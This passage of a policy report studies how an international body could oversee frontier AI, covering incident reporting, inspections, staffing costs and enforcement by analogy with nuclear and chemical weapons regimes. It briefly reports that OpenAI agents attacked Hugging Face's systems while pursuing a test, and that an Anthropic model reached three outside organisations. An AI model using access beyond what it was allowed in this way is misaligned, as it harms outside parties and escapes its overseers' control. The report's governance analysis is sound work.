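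But OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates included the attack and many of the key events before it, but left out May and June, when the behaviour first appeared. METR and Redwood could therefore explain how the agents had worked together much better than why nobody had stopped them earlier. For the earlier period, outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI. It published embarrassing facts about its missed warnings, but they could not easily tell whether it had published all of them.

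Hugging Face was a more independent source, because it had its own evidence of what the agents did in its systems. Adrien Carreira, one of the employees who investigated, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This supported OpenAI's claim that the models had been trying to solve their test, not to do damage. An oversight body could compare accounts in the same way if it had the right to ask victims as well as developers for their records.

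In a 2026 incident involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, the company knew what had happened weeks before it told the government. Better monitoring would have revealed what happened at Hugging Face sooner, but in the Medicare case the government needed a right to be told what the company already knew. A company may reasonably want time to establish the facts, and an early report may turn out to be wrong. A rule could allow for this by requiring a short notice within a few days and a full account later.

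### Protecting secrets

Developers and governments have good reasons to worry about inspections. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of an extremely expensive training run. Devices installed for inspectors could also contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage. An intelligence service has misused an inspectorate before, in the case of UNSCOM.

The objection is weaker for some kinds of information than for others. A competitor learns little of value from the number of chips in a data centre, though a military enemy might want to know where the data centre is. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Training methods, customers' data and model weights need much stronger protection.

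For these, the paper proposes a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply the computers and run the tests so that the developer could not fake the results. The developer would control the building and everything that left it, which would prevent the inspectors from taking the model. A test that sends out only "pass" or "fail" reveals almost nothing about the weights, which would fill two terabytes for a model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each. The inspectors could also keep their questions secret, making it harder for the developer to prepare a model for the test.

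Another answer is confidential computing, in which a chip runs an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to either side. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The trial shows the method can work between parties that cooperate. It is much less reliable against a hostile government, because it depends on the same kind of chip security that researchers have often broken.

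Inspectors can also use simpler precautions. Nuclear inspectors have worked with escorts from the host country for decades. Interviewers can keep to an agreed list of questions. Shavit suggests taking sampled chips to a neutral site, after removing any parts that store sensitive data, so that inspectors never enter the data centre. But each precaution gives the host some control over what inspectors see. An escort can watch who talks to the inspectors, and the host could tamper with a chip on the way to the neutral site.

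Some critics may worry more about the power that inspections would give governments than about theft. A system that monitors every large data centre could help a government control research or suppress companies it dislikes. The danger is greater if the same system can switch chips off. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to very large uses of compute and require several parties to approve any enforcement. The size limit protects universities and small companies, but it leaves dangerous work that needs few chips uninspected.

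Confidentiality is a strong reason not to let inspectors copy weights or read code freely. But it hardly justifies delaying notice of an accident, because a company can say which outside systems its model reached, and whether the danger is over, without revealing how the model works.

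## Staffing an AI oversight body: skills, numbers, pay and independence

A right to enter a laboratory and test its models is of little use to a body whose staff cannot judge what they find. Most people who can judge it work for AI developers, which pay several times what an international organisation can offer. In 1946 a group of American advisers concluded that a body of inspectors could not solve a similar problem with atomic energy.

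### The 1946 argument against relying on inspectors

The United States then had the only atomic bombs and was preparing for UN talks on how to control them. A government committee under Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to study the question. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three industrial executives.

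They began by looking for a way to make inspection work. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, unanimously rejected any system that relied on inspection alone. Their argument, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, went roughly as follows:

1. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy need mostly the same plants, so an inspector cannot tell from a plant what its owner intends.
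2. The technology keeps changing, and nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. Inspectors must therefore know at least as much as the people they inspect.
3. People with that much knowledge want to discover and build things. Few of them would take a job auditing other people's plants for signs of bad faith.
4. The job would need a great many of them, perhaps 300 for one large uranium enrichment plant. They would have to question employees of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked, which would cause resentment in any country.
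5. As long as nations run their own plants, each will suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion is itself a reason to cheat.
6. An international agency should therefore do the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the large reactors, and would also carry out research on atomic explosives.

The consultants thought that spotting a forbidden operation would be much simpler than catching the misuse of a lawful one. Under the plan, only the agency could mine uranium, so anyone else's mine would be illegal, whatever the owner planned to do with the ore.

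Countries would have kept the safer work, such as making radioactive materials for medicine in small reactors. The agency would have leased them the fuel and sent its own engineers to advise them. These engineers would have noticed anything odd during their visits, and their hosts would have had a reason to welcome them. The agency would also have spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants on its territory.

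The Soviet Union opposed the version that the United States took to the UN, and governments never created the agency.

### Testing the argument against the nuclear agency

The IAEA runs laboratories but no mines, enrichment plants or power reactors, which makes it close to the kind of agency the consultants expected to fail.

The consultants' staffing estimate now looks far too high. The IAEA has only about 275 inspectors. Its checks cover more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Cameras, seals and samples have replaced much of the watching that the consultants expected people to do. But the IAEA has an easier task than the one they had in mind, because it tries to detect missing material in time and does not guard every plant against theft. It also inspects very little in the countries that had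 the bomb first.

The IAEA's worst failure, in Iraq, only weakly supports the claim that inspectors fall behind. Iraq's secret programme separated uranium with large magnets, a method the United States had used during the Second World War. The inspectors knew enough to recognise the machines but had no information about where to look. When they needed a new technique, analysing tiny particles of uranium, they developed it in laboratories without having to run an enrichment plant.

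The consultants were closer to right about lawful plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid members to enrich uranium, and governments argued for two decades about the purpose of Iran's enrichment plants. Under the 1946 plan, the plants themselves would have been a violation, whatever their purpose.

### How much of the argument applies to AI

The opening premises apply more strongly to AI than they did to atomic energy. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. They also estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, still use procedures that date largely from 1997.

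The premise about motivation is weaker. The UK's AI Security Institute does not build frontier models, but it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tests developers' models before release and does its own research. Interesting research and early access to new models seem enough to attract some experts, though perhaps not to keep them. The Institute's careers page quotes a former chief scientist and a former research director.

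Taken literally, the conclusion would require an international body to build frontier AI itself, as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium would. This would cost far more than inspection and would create another set of dangerous models to protect. The consultants also relied on their belief that uranium was the only natural material that could start a chain reaction. They said control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could do it. AI has no exact equivalent to uranium, because although advanced chips are also scarce, anyone who steals a finished model can copy it.

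A body could get most of the benefits without building frontier models. The draft treaty against large training runs would prohibit keeping more than a handful of advanced chips outside a declared facility, whatever their use. This would give inspectors the clear sign of a violation that the consultants wanted. The body could keep up with the technology by studying models whose weights are public, developing its own tests, and placing engineers inside the leading companies. It would probably still learn about new training methods some months after the developers, a real weakness that even a rival laboratory would share.

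### What the existing AI bodies have

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies. It enforces the EU's AI Act and, since 2 August 2026, can demand documents, evaluate models and fine the companies that develop them. In May 2024 the Commission said the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Reaching that number took about two years. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports an official's count of 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit.

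Other counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety unit at 36. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes a Commission vice-president who said "over 40" and added that most had technical backgrounds. Nair (2026), in *The Enforcement Desk*, gives a higher total of about 165, which seems to add 40 planned posts to an out-of-date count of 125.

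In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office was adding 38 people. But Tech Policy Press describes these posts as a proposal, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 jobs for 2027 that are conditional on the budget. Meanwhile, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, including one batch to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

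The UK's AI Security Institute has more experts but no comparable legal powers. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute says more than 100 of its staff are technical and it receives £66 million a year. It also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). The Budget also set aside £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports. The institute can test unreleased models because companies cooperate, and they could stop doing so.

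The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation gets only $10 million a year, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The UN's scientific panel has only UN support staff, and its work requires no inspectors.

### Whom to hire, and what to pay them

The Commission's advertisement is a useful guide to the skills an oversight body needs. The Commission wants people who can test models, protect model weights, audit a company's risk management, and understand AI chips and their supply chain. It also wants specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks, and social scientists who can run experiments. Lawyers and paralegals would prepare cases, and operations staff would track each company's replies and notice inconsistencies or missed deadlines. A body that hired only machine-learning researchers would do this tracking badly.

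Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers earn $500,000 to $3 million, about 4 to 38 times as much. Transformer found that the AI Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Low taxes on EU salaries narrow the gap a little.

An oversight body does not have to match the highest industry salaries. Some experts will accept less because they care about the work, and many of the other specialists it needs, such as auditors and satellite analysts, cost less to hire. The UK institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic civil service salary of its technical staff. An international body could do the same, although other international civil servants might reasonably object to colleagues of the same rank earning three times as much.

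The EU also has recruitment problems besides pay. Transformer reports that hiring took several months and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applicants must be EU citizens, and the office is under pressure to balance nationalities. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. At least two of the office's staff left for the UK institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs.

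An international body could recruit from every country, but governments would probably press it to divide the jobs among nationalities. The 1946 consultants also wanted a wide mix of nationalities, partly so that countries would trust the agency. That mix would be hard to achieve for AI because so many of the experts work in the United States or China. A sensible compromise would be to apply national quotas to the whole organisation but let the technical teams hire the best candidates.

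Access to secret information is another obstacle. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how slow and restrictive security checks can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long out of classified discussions. According to the institute's careers page, the highest clearance usually requires more than ten years of residence. No government is likely to clear a whole international staff this way. The body would need its own rules for protecting secrets, and should base its findings as far as possible on evidence all its inspectors can see.

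### Keeping the staff independent

The chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, limits its staff to seven years of service. Such a limit lets people of more nationalities serve and brings in people with recent technical knowledge, which matters more in AI than in chemistry. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the OPCW's limit drives away expertise. On average, at least one employee in seven has to leave each year, and the replacements need time to learn.

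The limit can also make staff less independent. Inspectors who must leave in a year will be looking for other jobs, and the companies they inspect are likely employers. The EU's new contracts start at one year and can run for no more than six, so staff there face the same pressure sooner. It might be better to give analysts and senior inspectors permanent contracts, and use fixed terms for people who test the newest models.

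The body could also keep departing specialists on full pay for a year if they agree not to work for a developer during that time. If it employed 200 specialists and a seventh left each year, paying about 29 people $400,000 each would cost less than $12 million a year. Some recruits would dislike the restriction, but full pay would make it much easier to accept.

Recruits from a developer may have a larger conflict of interest, because they often own shares in it. Those who can most easily afford to accept an international body's salary may be the ones whose shares have made them rich. A blind trust, in which someone else manages the investments, does little good if the owner knows it holds shares in only one company. The body should require staff to sell such shares, or keep those staff off work involving that company and its competitors.

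The UN weapons inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s and UN peacekeeping headquarters both gained rare skills by borrowing officers, but lost some of their independence. National AI institutes could lend evaluators to help design tests, since other experts can check the design. But the body should use its own staff to interview a company's employees or handle model weights, because someone on loan could pass on what they learned without anyone noticing.

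Free equipment and services can create similar obligations. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. This may be a good bargain for a research laboratory, but an inspectorate that needed the same companies' credits would be in a weak position to criticise them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also compared 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Two-party treaties usually had each side inspect the other, but nearly half of the multilateral ones used inspectors from an international organisation. One reason is that dozens of countries cannot all inspect one another. The researchers also think governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral organisation's findings as political.

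Under IAEA agreements, a state can object to an individual inspector, even though inspectors are the agency's own staff. An AI agreement with the same rule would let a government reject the inspectors who best understood its developers, so the agreement should limit how many a government can refuse.

### Estimating the size of an AI inspectorate

Suppose a treaty covers 150 large data centres, and four inspectors visit each one four times a year for five days at a time. The visits take 12,000 person-days a year. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the body needs 120 inspectors.

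The 100-day figure is optimistic. IAEA inspectors average about 52 days because they also travel, train, and write reports. At that rate, the body would need 231 inspectors.

Visits of 20 person-days look about the right length. In his plan for random checks on AI chips, Shavit assumed that an inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about 19 per field day. At that rate, a 20-person-day visit would cover about 385 chips. If 1% of the chips at the site had been used in a forbidden training run, the inspectors would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of them. A visit of average IAEA length, about 4.6 person-days, would cover 88 chips and give them only a 59% chance. Both percentages are based on the assumptions that the chips keep the records Shavit describes and that a check always reveals a violation.

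The number of sites is much less certain. If 150 sites held all of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips, they would have to be very large, averaging about 135,000 chips each. At an average of 10,000 chips per site, there would be about 2,000 sites.

The body would also need teams based at the leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. A team of eight could assign two people each to training, testing, security and the company's internal use of its models. If there were 12 such developers, the teams would total 96 people.

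Evaluators would test the models. Suppose each developer finishes eight models a year that need a full test, half of them for internal use only. If a test takes five people six weeks, 96 tests take 2,880 person-weeks. The body would need about 65 evaluators, each working 44 weeks a year. It should have about another 65 people to do research and design better tests, for the reasons the 1946 consultants gave. The total of 130 is somewhat more than the technical staff of the UK institute.

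The estimate uses the IAEA's ratio of about two other employees, such as analysts and technicians, for each site inspector. It allows one support employee for every two resident staff or evaluators, and adds 10% for central administration, which the IAEA's department gets from the rest of the agency.

| Group | Calculation | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 12,000 person-days ÷ 52 | 231 |
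| Resident teams | 12 developers × 8 | 96 |
| Evaluators and researchers | 65 + 65 | 130 |
| Analysts and technicians | 231 × 2 | 462 |
| Support for resident teams and evaluators | 226 ÷ 2 | 113 |
| Central administration | 10% of the above | 103 |
| Total | | 1,135 |

In 2023 the IAEA's safeguards department cost about €224,000 ($265,000) per employee, including equipment and laboratories. At that rate, a staff of 1,135 would cost $301 million a year. Paying the 226 resident staff and evaluators an extra $300,000 each would add $68 million. Someone on $130,000 would then earn $430,000, which is still below the industry range.

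The body would also have to pay for the compute used in tests. The UK institute has warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" and that cheap ones can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). At an assumed $500,000 per model, 96 tests would cost $48 million, bringing the total to about $420 million a year.

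The UK institute's budget provides a rough check on this price. Its yearly funding divided by its 2025 staff is about £264,000 ($354,000) per employee. If the new body spent that much on every employee and its compute spending stayed the same, it would cost about $450 million.

### Changing the assumptions

Most rows change only one assumption. The row with 2,000 sites also cuts visits to one a year, and the last row changes both the time per test and the number of analysts and technicians.

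| Assumption | Staff | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1,135 | $420 million |
| Inspectors spend 100 days a year in the field | 770 | $320 million |
| Visits are as short as the IAEA's | 550 | $260 million |
| 2,000 sites, each visited once a year | 2,910 | $890 million |
| Resident teams of 30 | 1,570 | $610 million |
| Twice as many models to test | 1,350 | $560 million |
| Tests use ten times as much compute | 1,135 | $850 million |
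| AI tools halve the time for each test and the number of analysts and technicians | 830 | $330 million |

The number of sites has the largest effect on how many staff the body needs. The number of sites depends mainly on how strict the treaty is, because a low limit on training compute would bring many small data centres under inspection. Compute is the most uncertain cost. It could easily rise tenfold if testers had to give each model long and difficult tasks to find out what it can do.

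Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how, under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, a resident team of 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. An AI developer has no gate that every dangerous model must pass through, so a large team is probably less useful there than a small one with good access to the company's records and staff.

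In the original estimate, the body would have more staff than the IAEA's safeguards department, which has 848, and about twice as many as the whole OPCW, but fewer site inspectors than the IAEA. It would cost nearly twice as much as IAEA safeguards did in 2023, mainly because of higher pay, compute and the larger staff.

European proposals give numbers similar to the estimate's 226 resident staff and evaluators for the part of the work they cover. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Eight think tanks asked for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the safety and compliance units.

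Hiring might limit the body more than money does. The UK institute, which recruited unusually fast, reached about 250 people in roughly two years, or 125 a year. At that pace, the body would need nine years to hire 1,135 people, even if nobody left. If it limited employment to seven years, it could never grow beyond 875 people, because 125 would then be leaving each year. To reach 1,135, it would have to recruit faster or exempt many staff from the limit. Hiring evaluators and analysts first would also make sense, because they can work on public models and data before a treaty gives inspectors access to any sites.

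### How much AI tools might help

AI could translate documents, search satellite images, compare a company's declarations with its electricity use, and run many of the tests. If this halved both the number of analysts and technicians and the time people spend on each test, the body's staff would fall by about 27% (last row of the table). The reduction is limited because people would still have to visit the sites, interview employees and take responsibility for the findings.

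The saving might be much larger if AI improves as quickly as some developers expect. But the same tools would help developers produce more models, and the body would have to test those too. Automated tests may also use more compute, so part of the saving on salaries would go to data centres.

The best AI tools for inspection would probably come from the companies being inspected. A developer's model might rate that developer's other models too favourably, by design or by accident, and the company could withdraw access or see the inspectors' queries. The body could reduce these risks by running models with public weights on its own computers and comparing results from several suppliers' models. The models with public weights may be somewhat less capable than the ones the body has to test, so people would still need to check the most important results.

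### Where the money should come from

Most international organisations rely on assessed contributions, which are compulsory payments that each member makes according to a formula. These support permanent jobs better than voluntary contributions do, because voluntary donors can choose which work to fund and can stop at any time. Voluntary money can still help a body start quickly or buy equipment, but it should not pay the salaries of people who make findings about the donor.

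Compulsory contributions can still arrive late, as they have at the UN and the IAEA. If the United States and China together owed 45% of the $420 million, the same share as at the IAEA, and both paid six months late, the AI body would be short by about $95 million. It would need a reserve of at least that size to avoid cancelling inspections.

A fee on chips might be more dependable. Raising $420 million a year from 20 million frontier chips would require an annual fee of about $21 per chip, or 0.07% of a typical $30,000 price. Developers would struggle to argue that this would ruin them. The treaty should fix the rate in advance so that companies could not bargain over it during an investigation. Governments would still have to collect the fee, and a government angry about a finding could withhold the money, so the body would still need a reserve.

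## Acting on a finding when a state or company refuses

A government can turn away inspectors even when they are highly skilled and have good evidence. Weapons inspectors cannot punish anyone, so they report to a council of governments, which decides whether to respond.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

IAEA inspectors report to the agency's head, who reports to a board of 35 governments. The board can find a state in "non-compliance" by majority vote, and no member has a veto. On its own, the board can do little more than cut off technical help, so it refers serious cases to the Security Council. The Council relies on governments to search ships and freeze bank accounts to enforce any sanctions it orders.

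This process can fail at every step. The accused state can keep inspectors away from the evidence, and board members may delay a referral because they hope to negotiate. A permanent member can veto the Council's response, or governments can quietly ignore the sanctions. The steps protect states from hasty or biased accusations, but each approval gives someone another chance to stop the response, as with the air strikes in Bosnia that both the UN and NATO had to approve.

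### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. IAEA inspectors took samples to check this. One form of plutonium decays into the element americium at a known rate, and separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was last separated. The samples pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. American satellite pictures also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste.

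The IAEA demanded access to both sites on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April, only seven weeks after the demand. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions, and even then China abstained.

The inspectors did not know how much plutonium North Korea had, but they knew that its declaration was false. The governments that could have applied pressure worried more about starting a war or causing North Korea to collapse than about the false declaration. In 1994 the United States offered fuel oil and two power reactors in return for a freeze on plutonium production, which inspectors monitored for eight years. The deal broke down in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea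 expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear programme until after that test.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that reported on violations of those sanctions.

### Iran

Referral to the Security Council had more effect on Iran. After the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and, when it did not, imposed several rounds of sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). American and European restrictions on Iranian oil and banks added much more pressure. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

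The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal expected that Russia or China might veto any later attempt to restore UN sanctions, so they made restoration the default. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on 27 September (United Nations, *No Agreement on Way Forward, UN Political Chief Tells Security Council*). Several states, including Russia and China, rejected the procedure as legally flawed. The snapback got around the veto, but it could not make governments enforce sanctions they considered invalid.

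The Iran nuclear deal had begun to fail much earlier, in 2018, when the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions even though the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. A state has less reason to keep complying with an inspectorate if a powerful government punishes it anyway.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance over traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June for their safety, and Iran passed a law in July suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the board passed another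 resolution. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February 2026.

By late 2026 IAEA inspectors in Iran had access only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant. It was the only site they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

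Bomb damage does not explain all of Iran's refusals to admit inspectors. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that the 2025 strikes did not hit. Three are units at Bushehr, and inspectors had no access to the other ten in the months before the agency's June 2026 report. Iran does have a reason to be afraid, since the strikes hit sites that inspectors had been visiting.

The IAEA's board voted on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after finding it in non-compliance. The referral needed a separate resolution (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China could block any measures (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). When the IAEA's head, Rafael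 Grossi, briefed the Council on 27 October, Russia and China voted against the agenda. They could not veto it because the vote was procedural, and they lost by 11 to two, with two abstentions.

The agency had enough inspectors. Grossi told the Council that they had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the previous year and had for months been ready to return to Iran, as reported in Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The agency also had very good information. Just before the war, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. The estimated stockpile would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

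Israel and the United States have far more power than any inspectorate will have, but when they used it to destroy Iran's enrichment plants, the IAEA lost track of the country's enriched uranium. Satellite pictures have shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored some of it, but satellites cannot measure how much is there. The pictures have not shown any attempt to rebuild the bombed plants, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. In November the agency proposed gradual steps towards a return of inspectors (Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Their return probably depends on Iran believing that it will not be bombed again.

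### Syria

In Syria's civil war, OPCW fact-finders could report that chemical weapons had been used, but their mandate at first did not let them name the attacker. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for attacks with mustard gas.

The Council decided in 2013 that it would impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. In February 2017, members proposed sanctions based on the investigators' findings, but Russia and China vetoed them. That October, Russia also vetoed an extension of the investigation, two days before the investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Russia blocked two more attempts to extend the investigation in November, and its mandate ended.

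Other governments then moved the task of identifying attackers to the OPCW, where nobody has a veto. Its members voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to let its own staff do this. The new team later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one at Douma that killed 43 people. The members' main response, in 2021, was to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation.

This was a very light punishment for killing people with gas. The investigators had enough staff and information, but nobody had agreed to act on what they found. Still, by continuing the investigation, the OPCW's members preserved evidence that prosecutors might use now that the government has fallen. An AI body could likewise protect its investigators' findings from a veto, even if states insist on one over punishment.

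### Economic levers over AI developers

AI developers depend on customers, chips, data centres and legal permission to operate. Governments and companies can withhold these without using armed force.

| Lever | Who holds it | Time to take effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Governments of large markets, and the EU | Weeks or months | Models that a developer uses only internally |
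| Chip supply | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and a few companies there | Months or years | Chips that the developer already has |
| Cloud services | A few large companies, mostly American, and their governments | Hours or days | Developers with their own data centres |
| Licences for training or data centres | The government where the developer works | Days, if the law allows it | A government that protects its own developers |

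The times are rough estimates and assume that the holder wants to act. Cutting off cloud services looks fastest, because the provider only has to close an account. But some providers would be cutting off companies they partly own. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic.

American restrictions on chip sales to China show how slowly cutting off supply works. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a slower version, the H800, to stay within the limits, and the government took another year to ban it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The restrictions made chips scarcer and more expensive in China, but a determined developer could still build a strong model.

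National governments also use export restrictions for their own purposes. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. If an international body had been relying on the restriction to enforce a finding, a trade deal could have removed its main means of pressure.

A treaty could require the holders of these levers to act whenever an international body confirmed a violation, so that refusing to act would at least breach the treaty too.

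### What the European Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission is the only supranational body with legal power over frontier developers. Since August 2026, it has been able to restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with €50 billion in turnover would be €1.5 billion. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn or recalled from the European market (etailment, *EU-Kommission*, 2026).

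The Commission began by sending developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, five days earlier than Mondaq does. The Commission's AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so it doesn't have to rely only on what companies choose to disclose. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

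The Commission also asked about the Hugging Face attack and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission had judged the companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient.

On 6 November the AI Office sent the two companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Commission can punish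 a company for hiding an incident, but the threat of a fine does little when the company has not noticed the incident.

The Commission may soon open formal investigations of both companies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected them in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers. It has not announced any fine, restriction or recall under these powers, but this is weak evidence that it will be timid, because four months is not long for a case of this kind. In July it fined Google €890 million under a different digital law, which suggests that it is willing to confront a large American company.

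The legal position is less certain. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models on the market, not those still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act does apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. The rule seems sensible, but courts have not tested it. Even if they accept it, the Commission would gain power only after something had gone wrong.

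A recall would also do little directly about the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI attributed mainly to a model it used only internally. The Commission could threaten the company's European sales until the company changed how it ran its tests. That might well work, because Europe is a large market. But the company could also leave, which would hurt European businesses that relied on its models. The American government might retaliate too, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

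The European Commission can impose serious penalties, but its AI safety unit has fewer than 50 people and is still building secure facilities for testing models. The IAEA's position in Iran is in some ways the opposite, because it has experienced inspectors and established methods but cannot force a state to let them in.

### When a referral is slower than a training run

Under the draft treaty against large training runs, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and an appeal to the Security Council. In an emergency they could skip these and sabotage a project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack the data centre. Governments that see less danger in large training runs would probably regard this clause as an excuse for war, and the bombing of Iran has given them more reason to do so.

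The proposal to certify countries uses trade bans instead. These are much less dangerous, but a trade ban takes months to hurt anyone.

One objection to both is that AI development could move faster than the procedure. The IAEA's board took 454 days after its finding to refer Iran to the Security Council. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could complete a training run the size of GPT-4's in about two months, so it could finish seven in that time. The North Korean referral came seven weeks after the IAEA's demand, which would still be long enough for most of one run. Once a model exists, its developer can copy the weights to another country before a board can meet.

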